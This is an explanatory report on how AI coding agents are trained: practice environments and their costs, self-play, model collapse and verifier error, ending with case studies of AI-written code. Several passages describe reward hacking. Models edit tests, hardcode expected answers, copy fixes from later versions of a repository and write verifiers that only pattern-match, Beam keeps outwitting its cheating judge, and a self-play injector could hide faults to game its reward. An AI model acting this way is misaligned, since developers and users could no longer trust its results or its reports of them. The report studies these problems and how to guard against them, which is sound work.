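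If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a pass and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, this chance is 28% for 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

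A set of tasks that suited last year's model may therefore be too easy for this year's, so a lab has to keep making harder ones. Tasks that are too hard can become useful later, or sooner if the model gets help. The KAT-Coder team took tasks that the model had never solved and added hints about what to inspect, which raised the pass rate to roughly 20%. They then had a model write a new trajectory that reached the same solution without the hints, and used that trajectory for training.

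### How many tasks developers have built

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published set of practice tasks, built at Alibaba. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller set, OpenSWE, and reports what it cost.

| Set | Environments | Programming languages | Share of builds that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Universe (February 2026) | 807,693 | more than 10 | 75.9% |
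| KAT-Coder-V2.5 (July 2026) | over 100,000 | 12 | 57.2% |
| OpenSWE (March 2026) | 45,320 | Python only | about 8% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | over 10,000 | 9 | not published |

The success rates are hard to compare because each team chose its pull requests differently, but building has become easier. The KAT-Coder team raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% by starting each build from a prepared base and giving the agent a library of installations that had worked before. Guo and colleagues also reused old installations. On their test of 1,000 tasks, 38.4% of builds met both conditions, and each build took about an hour.

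Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They discarded those without tests and those that changed too many files or lines, and favoured those with a linked problem report. The remaining million or so yielded 717,122 environments, and pull requests without a linked report added 90,571, for a total of 807,693. About 2.4% of the original pull requests became practice tasks. If public repositories hold about 300 million pull requests, as daVinci-Dev estimates, the same rate would give about 7 million tasks.

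Those tasks would leave out much of what engineers find hard. The filter removes large changes, which would have made the longest tasks. Guo and colleagues also found that builds fail more often for larger repositories. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best agent built working environments for 85% of Python changes but only 58% of those in C and C++, which are common in operating systems and other basic software. So pull requests can supply many tasks, but mostly small changes to projects that are easy to install.

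Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on their 45,320 environments, or about $20 each. They spent another $576,000 on having a model attempt every task four times and keeping those that it solved once or twice. About 9,000 environments were left, which brings the total cost to about $160 for each one kept. Four-fifths of the environments ran correctly but weren't kept, so the number of environments a developer has is a poor guide to how many useful tasks it has.

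### Errors in the tasks

A task can meet the conditions in step 4 and still be flawed. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the task was to check a full commit hash (the code that identifies a saved change), but the test accepted just the first seven characters. In another, the request named the file and the text to change, so the model had nothing to work out. Chen and colleagues trained an agent to spot poor tasks, but it agreed with human reviewers only 79% of the time.

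The container system that runs practice tasks can also fail. The KAT-Coder team audited early training attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one fault caused by this system rather than by the model. One kind of fault made verifiers read the wrong settings, which reversed the result for 6% to 7% of attempts. The team had blamed the training algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. Repairing the container system cut the error rate to below 2%, and training runs collapsed about a tenth as often. Faults like these may have caused some of the slow progress that people attribute to reinforcement learning itself.

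### What models gain from the tasks

The first few thousand examples can help a lot. Guo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt their tasks, then trained other models to imitate 3,872 of those attempts. A model with 32 billion parameters went from solving 7.5% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified to solving 54.6%. But a model that already had a lot of similar training improved only from 58.0% to 62.8%. Much of the first model's gain probably came from learning the basics of working as an agent.

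Larger sets still help. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 successful attempts, and its score on the same test rose from 50.3% to over 61%. On a version with several programming languages, it rose from about 31% to over 46%. Fu and colleagues found that each doubling of training added roughly the same number of points, and they saw no sign of levelling off. Steady progress would therefore need exponentially more training.

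These experiments used practice tasks to produce trajectories for imitation, but the tasks also work for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used it to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-language test from about 32% to 42%. In the largest run with published details, the company Reflection trained its Beam model on nearly a million tasks for four weeks. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model made over 100 million attempts, about 100 per task, and its scores were still improving when the run ended. The tasks covered mathematics, science and office work as well as software, and Reflection selected them from several million candidates.

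### The 10,000-year estimate

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated how much practice a lab would need if it used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. They measured practice by how long the tasks would take a person. They started from DeepSeek-R1, which they say was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years of nonstop work.

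Barnett and colleagues estimated that this stage took 6 × 10²³ operations. A run as large as a leading model's pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If developers kept the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data, they would need a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years' worth. Barnett and colleagues rounded this to 10,000 years and claimed only that it was probably the right order of magnitude.

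The starting point looks too high. DeepSeek describes the 600,000 items as worked solutions for a later stage of training by imitation, and about a third of them concern code. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. That run had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions. At five minutes each, those questions amount to two years of practice instead of six, and the larger run would need about 2,000 years' worth.

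Other assumptions affect the estimate just as much. If a lab sampled 64 attempts per task instead of 16, it would use four times the computing power on each task and need a quarter as many tasks. But if DeepSeek's problems took people 20 minutes on average, the estimate would be four times as high. Software may also require more or fewer tokens per minute of human work than mathematics does.

Ten thousand years of continuous work is 87.6 million hours. If each task took a person four hours, a lab would need about 22 million tasks. Existing pull requests could supply perhaps a third of them, and most of those would probably take less than four hours.

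### Copying existing software

Barnett and colleagues propose to make up the difference with "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed description. The original program serves as the verifier, because a developer can give both versions the same input and check that the outputs match. Training would start with simple command-line tools and move on to websites, professional software and games.

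There is a lot of software to copy. Barnett and colleagues cite estimates that Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V each took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort. Rebuilding a large program could also provide long tasks, which pull requests don't. The model would have to follow detailed instructions, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working to a high standard on something that might take a person a month.

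Developers have started to use the idea. The MindForge researchers applied it to command-line programs, and Reflection applied it to parts of programs. At Reflection, an agent removed a substantial feature and its tests from a working repository, then described what was missing. A model had to rebuild the feature. Hidden tests had to fail without the feature and pass when Reflection restored the original code. Other agents searched for leftover copies that would let a model cheat.

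Replication still requires skilled work on verifiers. Two booking sites may behave identically on a thousand ordinary appointments but differ when two patients choose the same slot at the same moment, so someone has to think to test that case. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take substantial engineering effort and that copying a program exactly is unlike most software work. A model that rebuilt the clinic's site from a full description would get a lot of practice at building, but none at finding out what the clinic wanted. They doubt that this kind of training would be enough to automate all work.

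### What the tasks would cost

Most of the prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave in January 2026 were between $200 and $2,000 per task. The table's figures are calculated from those prices and the estimates of task time, and are not forecasts from either source. Every row assumes four-hour tasks and counts a year as 8,760 hours, as Barnett and colleagues did.

| Human task time | Tasks | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
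|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years (their rounded estimate) | 22 million | $4.4 billion | $44 billion |
| 6,000 years (before rounding) | 13 million | $2.6 billion | $26 billion |
| 2,000 years (using R1-Zero's questions) | 4.4 million | $0.9 billion | $8.8 billion |

A large AI company could afford the lower figures. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. The highest figure is more than twice OpenAI's projected spending. Labs could share the cost, since many sellers offer the same task to several customers and charge four or five times as much for exclusive use.

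A price of $200 is probably too low for a four-hour task, though. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, values an hour of a decent software engineer's time at about $100. At that rate, having one engineer solve the task to confirm it is possible would cost $400, not counting the cost of writing it. Sellers could charge less if they made similar tasks in batches, as Greenblatt expects, or if AI did the checking.

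The 10,000-year estimate comes from the founders of Mechanize, which sells environments. They have also argued that labs should pay more for each environment. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated that a lab might soon spend $480 on computing power for each task in a training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $2,400 over five runs, so they thought saving money by using a $100 task would make little sense.

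The principle is reasonable, but the numbers favor sellers. They cite DeepSeek-R1 for the figure of 64 attempts, but its report gives 16, which would lower the total to $600. The $15 is also a retail price, and Greenblatt points out that labs pay less than that for their own computing power. He expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing power to train with them.

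### Graders that models can game

More money won't help if the tasks reward the wrong behaviour. A model may learn to pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. If the clinic's test checks only that no patient receives two messages, a program that sends none will pass. Models have also edited the tests, written code that returns only the expected answers, and found the real fix in a later version of the repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task.

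The agents that build environments take shortcuts too. Some that Chen and colleagues tested wrote verifiers that searched the source code for the text of the repair instead of running the program. Such a verifier gives the right result before and after the real repair, so it meets the conditions in step 4, but it would reject a correct solution with different wording. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to succeed on 85% of builds, but the figure fell to 78% once the researchers excluded these verifiers.

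To test tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, Reflection had an agent with a list of known tricks try to pass them without solving the problem. The team discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. During training, another model examined the software solutions that passed and withdrew the reward from any it judged to be cheating. The team had to keep updating this judge's instructions because Beam kept finding new tricks. Verifiers therefore need continuing work, which may increase as models become more capable.

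### Skills that tests ignore

A task that a model can't cheat on can still teach poor engineering. The clinic's engineer scattered the wording of reminders across four files, and the program still passed all its tests. A model practising on that task would receive the same reward for this design as for a tidy one.

Developers can have a model judge the quality of the work. The KAT-Coder team scores whether an attempt follows the project's conventions, makes only necessary changes and includes checks of the results. These habits are worth teaching, and the judge can assess them immediately. However, it can only guess whether the code will be easy to change in a year, because nobody has tried to change it yet.

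Judges are also easier to fool than tests. DeepSeek left them out of R1's training on reasoning problems because models learn to exploit them in long runs. It did use a model's judgement to score answers to general requests, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Reflection's judge for software tasks avoids part of this problem because it can take away a reward but never grant one, so the code must still pass the tests. That safeguard doesn't work for a skill that has no test, such as choosing which questions to ask the clinic.

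Human experts could write tasks for some of these skills, but it takes time to scale up this work. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, and that the main bottleneck was managing them and checking their work. A researcher described having to make sure contractors weren't using a language model to do the work. Another founder said the company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the required quality. So labs can't immediately turn money into good tasks, even if they have billions of dollars to spend.

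### Whether practice carries over to other work

The number of tasks labs need depends on how much training on one task improves performance on others. Barnett and colleagues, like Amodei, expect varied practice to do for reinforcement learning what broad pretraining did for language models such as GPT-3. They think training across thousands of environments will produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

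Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that better environments would not make progress jump above its existing trend. Labs had been improving their environments throughout the previous year, so the trend already included those gains. Moving more people onto the problem would take them away from other work that was nearly as useful. He expected AI to help gradually, first by helping people build mediocre environments and only later by building good ones alone. He still thought better environments would account for a substantial part of future progress, and accepted that a jump was possible if labs had so far gained very little from good ones.

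Progress since then has been faster than the trend Greenblatt described, though not sudden. He extrapolated that within three years AI would complete half of the month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. To reach that point from GPT-5's level, the time horizon would have to double about every six months, while METR's later results imply that it doubles every 3.6 months. Labs also changed their models and used more computing power over this period, so the faster growth doesn't show that environments were responsible.

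Experiments from 2026 give more direct evidence. After training on OpenSWE's programming tasks, Fu and colleagues' larger model improved from 60.4% to 72.6% on a mathematics test and from 20.3% to 25.0% on a science test. But it had learned by imitating another model's attempts, and the baseline had only been pretrained, so some of the gain may have come from copying a more capable model's reasoning or from learning how to answer questions. *DockSmith* (2026) reports transfer between more closely related skills. Including software installation tasks in a model's training improved its scores on repairing code and using a command line.

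Beam's training run provides a better test of reinforcement learning. The run included no web-search tasks until it was 83% complete, yet between 27% and 83% of the way through, Beam's score on a test of finding information online rose from 50.1 to 57.9. Web search wasn't entirely new to Beam, which had seen examples during a short imitation stage beforehand, but practice at other tasks still seems to have made it better at searching.

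The transfer has limits. The KAT-Coder team found that models trained with one set of tools can come to depend on its details and make more errors when the command format changes, so the team now varies the tools during training. Reflection used only mathematics, science and competitive programming tasks for about a quarter of Beam's run, and reports that software engineering scores held steady during this phase. If a quarter of such a large run on related subjects did little for software engineering scores, labs will still need practice tasks drawn from software engineering itself.

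## Training on code and tasks that models generate

Existing pull requests can supply only some of the practice tasks that labs may need, and experts build new ones slowly. Models may be able to make the missing data themselves, in one of three ways:

- Rewriting: a model turns existing code into cleaner or more varied text.
- Filtering: a model writes many solutions to a problem, and developers keep the ones that pass a check.
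- Self-play: a model invents tasks, which it or a copy of it then solves.

### Rewriting and filtering

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese retailer JD.com rewrote and filtered code to train a language model. Another model reworked code from GitHub to read more like documentation or instructions, without changing what the code did. The developers discarded results that closely resembled the originals, had a small model score the rest for quality, and kept those with high scores.

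Rewriting code mainly improves its quality. A model can give code clearer names and add comments, but it can't supply reasons that the programmers never wrote down.

The developers had a model write full solutions to science and mathematics problems, then kept those that matched a known answer or the answer that a majority of attempts reached. A known answer comes from outside the model, but a majority vote only checks whether the model's answers are consistent, so a mistake it makes consistently will pass the filter. For code, tests usually replace the known answer, as they did for the 500,000 successful attempts that Chen and colleagues used.

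Synthetic data of all kinds made up more than 60% of the tokens in JD.com's mid-training. But rewriting requires existing code, and filtering requires problems for models to solve. Self-play could supply those problems as well.

### A model that breaks and repairs software

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and Go and became better than any person at both by playing against itself. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model acts as both the injector, which breaks a working program, and the solver, which repairs it. The researchers give the model a container with a code repository and the software needed to run the code, but no problem reports or instructions for running the tests.

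On the clinic's booking site, one round would go like this:

1. The injector explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and writes a script that lists which ones pass.
2. It breaks the program by deleting code from several files or by undoing an old change. For example, it might remove the code that remembers which reminders have gone out.
3. It deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the fault, because real faults often survive where no test covers them.
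4. Automatic checks confirm that the original program passes the chosen tests and that the broken one fails enough of them. They also restore the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file had no part in the fault, and the task is invalid.
5. The solver receives the broken program and the missing tests, which serve as its description of what the program should do. It can't look up the old code, because the system has erased the project's history.
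6. The system puts the original test files back and runs them on each of the solver's attempts, usually eight.
7. Some failed repairs become new tasks, in which the solver has to fix a program that it has itself made worse.

The solver's reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the task fails the checks in step 4
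- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

The injector therefore receives a reward of 0.775 if one of the solver's eight attempts succeeds, and 0.1 if four do. The formula rewards harder tasks more, but if a task is too hard, all eight attempts will probably fail. Wei and colleagues calculate that the injector does best with tasks that the solver completes about 20% of the time.

This formula hardly mattered in practice, because a simpler reward that only checked whether tasks were valid worked almost as well. The instructions for breaking the program made more difference. When the researchers asked for bugs without saying how to create them, the injector made trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned little from them. Telling the injector to delete whole sections of code worked better, and a mixture of deletions and reversals of past code changes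 worked best.

The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter version of CWM that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same repositories with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher throughout training, even though both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which self-play had not used.

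This result is good evidence that a shortage of written tasks need not stop training, but weaker evidence that models can do without human data, because people wrote the repositories whose code the injector deletes and the solver learns to restore. Self-play gets more practice out of each repository than its merged pull requests would provide, but it doesn't show the model kinds of software that nobody has written.

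### Self-play with fewer human examples

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already tried self-play without repositories. Their model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The table shows average scores on standard tests of programming and mathematics.

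| Starting model | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

On programming alone, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 61.6, against 61.3 for the best similar model trained on human-selected tasks. Most of its gain was in mathematics, which it had not practised, so self-play may have mainly taught it to use what it had learned in pretraining. Human data still did better with Llama, raising the average to 20.5 when the model trained on selected mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python and still not know what real codebases contain.

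Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, built their own version of Wei and colleagues' self-play method and got a much smaller improvement. Their model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores vary between runs. They used only 101 source issues, and their model had already been through the later stages of training, so it may have had less room to improve.

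Liang and colleagues also found that the model learned nothing from most of the invented tasks. Out of 63 groups of four attempts, 47 failed completely and 3 passed completely, so only 13 had a mix of passes and failures to learn from. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. They raised the score to 31.7% by training on the stronger model's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning.

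A lab may be able to improve the world's best model even though no stronger model exists to teach it. In another experiment by the same researchers, the teacher was slightly weaker than the student overall but could solve some tasks that the student couldn't. The student still improved, from 195 to 208 of 688 test tasks. With further rounds, scores eventually levelled off, at 32.0% with 101 source issues and 33.3% with 1,000.

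Tasks that models generate can also become less like real ones. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a model to break and repair short Python functions. At first the model got better at repairing bugs made by people, but then it got worse. Tests can confirm that a program is broken, but they can't show whether a person would make that bug.

Choi and colleagues fixed much of this with 900 reference bugs. People had written or edited half of them, and the rest were mistakes that models had made while trying to write correct code. The researchers rewarded the injector for making similar bugs and added the reference bugs to the solver's practice. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 36.1% after self-play with the reference bugs. Even 50 reference bugs helped, so self-play may need only a little realistic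 data, at least for short functions.

### What a model can learn from itself

A common objection to all these methods is that a model can't learn from itself anything it didn't already know. Information theory has a precise version of this, called the data-processing inequality. Let M be a fact about the world, D the data a model has seen, and Y anything the model writes using only that data. Then

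I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If nothing in the data reveals that the clinic's patients share phones, nothing the model writes will reveal it either.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a related argument about training. Suppose a new model R learns to predict text written by an old model Q. Its average loss is

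H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the new model can't change. KL(Q‖R) measures how much the two models differ. It is never negative and is zero when they are identical, so the new model gets the lowest possible loss by being an exact copy. Errors in training may make it differ from the old model, but minimizing this loss does not make it better.

The argument applies only if imitation is the only goal and nothing outside the model selects or corrects its output. Zenil and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply when the rules of chess, a proof checker or a trusted set of tests does this, even if the model generates every example. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out filtering or Wei and colleagues' self-play. It applies more strongly to an AI that tries to improve in every field at once, because that AI would also have to improve its own tests.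 If it judged those tests by its own standards, it might become more consistent without becoming more correct.

The data-processing inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so in the formal sense AlphaZero's games added almost no information. But no real player can work out all the consequences of the rules, and AlphaZero learned a great deal from playing.

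In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. To show how computation can create it, they used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps under three rules that were equally short and took the same amount of computation to run. The models learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another because its results looked random. They kept improving on the third for as long as training continued, because only that rule had produced much structure for them to learn.

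Breaking and repairing software probably resembles the third rule. Deleting a function takes a moment, but rebuilding it requires understanding how the rest of the program uses it. Finzi and colleagues recommend data like this, which is easy to produce but hard to work backwards from. They also warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with a particular task.

The two theories are compatible. Computation can reveal anything the code determines, such as whether it sends duplicate reminders, but facts about the clinic's patients have to come from outside.

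### When training on model output makes models worse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when models train on generated text without any outside check. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. As they repeated this over several generations, the models got steadily worse at predicting real text, which they call model collapse.

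When models train on code that earlier models generated, rare material disappears first. Suppose one program in a million correctly handles the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. If a model generates a million programs, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of handling that hour correctly, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. A model trained only on those programs would then have no example to learn from, and neither would later models trained the same way.

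This result depends on each generation learning from the unfiltered output of the one before. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. Their language models stayed as good or improved, while models that trained only on the latest output got worse. Increasing the amount of synthetic data without keeping the original slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Developers can easily keep the original code, since they already have collections such as The Stack.

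A model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing collapse as highly sensitive to even a tiny share of synthetic data. Part of this disagreement may be about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed only if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next, and note that other researchers use the word differently.

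*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains that new real data also helps. In a simplified model by Zenil and colleagues, the share of real data can shrink towards zero without doing lasting harm, as long as it shrinks slowly. The original error eventually disappears if the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of the error remains forever if the share shrinks faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on.

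### When the verifier makes mistakes

Tests can keep bad code out of the training data, but they make mistakes too. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. These rates are only an illustration, since real ones vary from task to task. If a share p of the model's attempts is correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

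The table applies this to 10,000 attempts.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Share of kept solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

The same verifier is therefore reliable on tasks the model can often do but unreliable on tasks the model can rarely do, which are the ones it can learn the most from. If only 2% of attempts are correct, the verifier would have to accept about 0.4% of wrong solutions, instead of 5%, for 83% of the solutions it accepts to be correct.

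Filtering still helps at first, raising the share of correct solutions from 2% to 28%. The next round depends on what the model learns from the wrong solutions the verifier accepted. If the model made new mistakes and the verifier again caught 95% of them, the share would rise to 88%. But if the model learned to reproduce the solutions it had trained on, the verifier would accept the same wrong ones again and the share would stay at 28%.

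A second verifier with the same error rates would also raise the share to 88% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But their mistakes will often be related. If a model misreads the request and writes both the solution and the tests, the tests will contain the same misreading.

Self-play adds another problem, because the injector can be rewarded for the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier had a 5% chance of accepting a wrong solution, an impossible task would still get at least one pass in eight attempts about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues' formula gives the injector a high reward for a single pass, even though the task teaches the solver nothing useful.

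Wei and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the injector adds code that fails at random, at the rate that earns the injector the most reward, and hides it so well that the solver can't remove it. More plausibly, an injector might keep using one kind of bug and make it harder to find. Chess doesn't have this weakness, because neither player can change the rules. Wei and colleagues therefore advise against running self-play to its limit and recommend basing tasks on large amounts of varied, real code.

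### Which software work has good enough verifiers

The table gives a rough judgement of how well developers can check each kind of work automatically.

| Work | Available check | Good enough for training on generated data? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault that a test can reproduce | Run the tests | Yes |
| Making a program faster | Time it and run the tests | Yes, if the tests cover what the program does |
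| Copying or translating a program | Compare its output with the original's | Mostly, but rare cases are easy to miss |
| Writing tests | Run them on working and broken versions | Mostly, if the faults are realistic |
| Building a feature from a full description | Run tests based on the description | Partly, since the tests may leave things out |
| Deploying a program | Try it on simulated servers | Partly, since real users behave differently |
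| Design and code review | Ask another model | Not yet |
| Finding out what a customer wants | Ask a simulated customer | No |

Developers could test some design choices by having agents make a series of changes, such as adding a second language to the clinic's reminders, to two versions of a program and seeing which version caused fewer failures. This would take hours instead of a year, but someone would need to know which changes real customers are likely to request.

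Talking to customers is harder to practise this way. Wei and colleagues argue that self-play is unlikely to improve a model's communication with people, because two copies of a model can do well by developing a shorthand that only they understand. Their system avoids the problem by describing every task with tests instead of words. A model could practise asking questions with a simulated clinic manager, but the manager wouldn't mention that patients share phones unless its developers had learned this from a real clinic or guessed it.

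## How much of software work AI does already

Models trained on this mixture of old code, purpose-built tasks and generated data already do a large part of software work, despite the gaps in their data. The evidence is strongest for writing and translating code, and weaker for deciding what to build and for maintaining software over many years.

### Writing code

Programmers download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, more than 22 million times a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to decide when to release each piece of memory, and mistakes of this kind kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of them before a program runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days that May:

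1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
2. Agents went through the code to determine how long the program needs each piece of memory.
3. They translated three files as a trial.
4. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest of the 1,448 files. One copy wrote each file, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
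5. None of the code worked at this stage. Agents corrected it until it compiled, then until it passed every test on six platforms.

Sumner spent most of those days reading the agents' output, and usually fixed problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than the code. For example, two minutes into the fourth step, agents sharing a repository began undoing one another's work, so Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible.

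GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent more gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced the program in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) recounts that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, but that engineer had a team's support. By late August, GitHub had moved its command-line tool to the new software, and only the part that users see was still in the old language (GitHub, 2026).

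| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, about 780,000 of Rust | more than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| People | one engineer supervising | one engineer doing most of the work, backed by a team |
| Estimated time by hand | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one or two years |

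The engineers who led the rewrites estimated how long the work would take by hand, and their estimates may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that colleagues usually keep adding features to the old program while others rewrite it, so a job planned for nine months can take 18 months or more than two years. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this delay because the old program hardly changes in that time.

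Both projects were unusually favourable cases because they had an existing program to check against. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. On Linux alone, about 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The old program's behaviour also settled nearly every question about what the new one should do. Barnett and colleagues want to use the same advantage in replication training.

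Even so, the tests missed at least 19 faults, which the team has since fixed. In one case, Claude left a placeholder of 64 where the old code used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies benefit from success stories. But there is some outside evidence for the Bun rewrite. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on a personal computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new version of Bun, which suggests that the new version was already running on a very large number of machines.

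Agents can also write large programs that have no original to copy. *Harness Engineering*, an OpenAI article from February 2026, describes a product that three engineers, later seven, built in five months from an empty repository. Agents wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code, and OpenAI estimates that the project took a tenth of the usual time. The project is good evidence that AI can do the coding, but people still supplied much of what repositories leave out. The engineers specified what to build, designed the agents' environments, and set up ways for the agents to detect their own mistakes.

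### Testing and review

Agents now do a lot of testing as well. Since the rewrite, a program has continuously fed unusual inputs to Bun and sent any failures to Claude, which reproduces them and proposes fixes for a person to review. The program had run 100 billion tests by July, which led to about 15 pull requests.

Human review is harder to scale up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21 to 44, and by the end of the study AI was writing about 90% of them.

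AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed that month, and could attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could have come from better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

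The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped by relying on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the code will be easy to change in a few years. The company was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories.

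Public AI projects have a similar problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories and finds that people review about 80% of pull requests that show no sign of AI use. The rate is typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI-written code. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

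More training data would relieve this bottleneck only if it made AI reviewers good enough to trust. The most useful data would link each review to the faults that appeared months later, but companies keep most of those records private. A company also has to decide who is responsible if code that nobody has read exposes a patient's records.

### From code to software that people use

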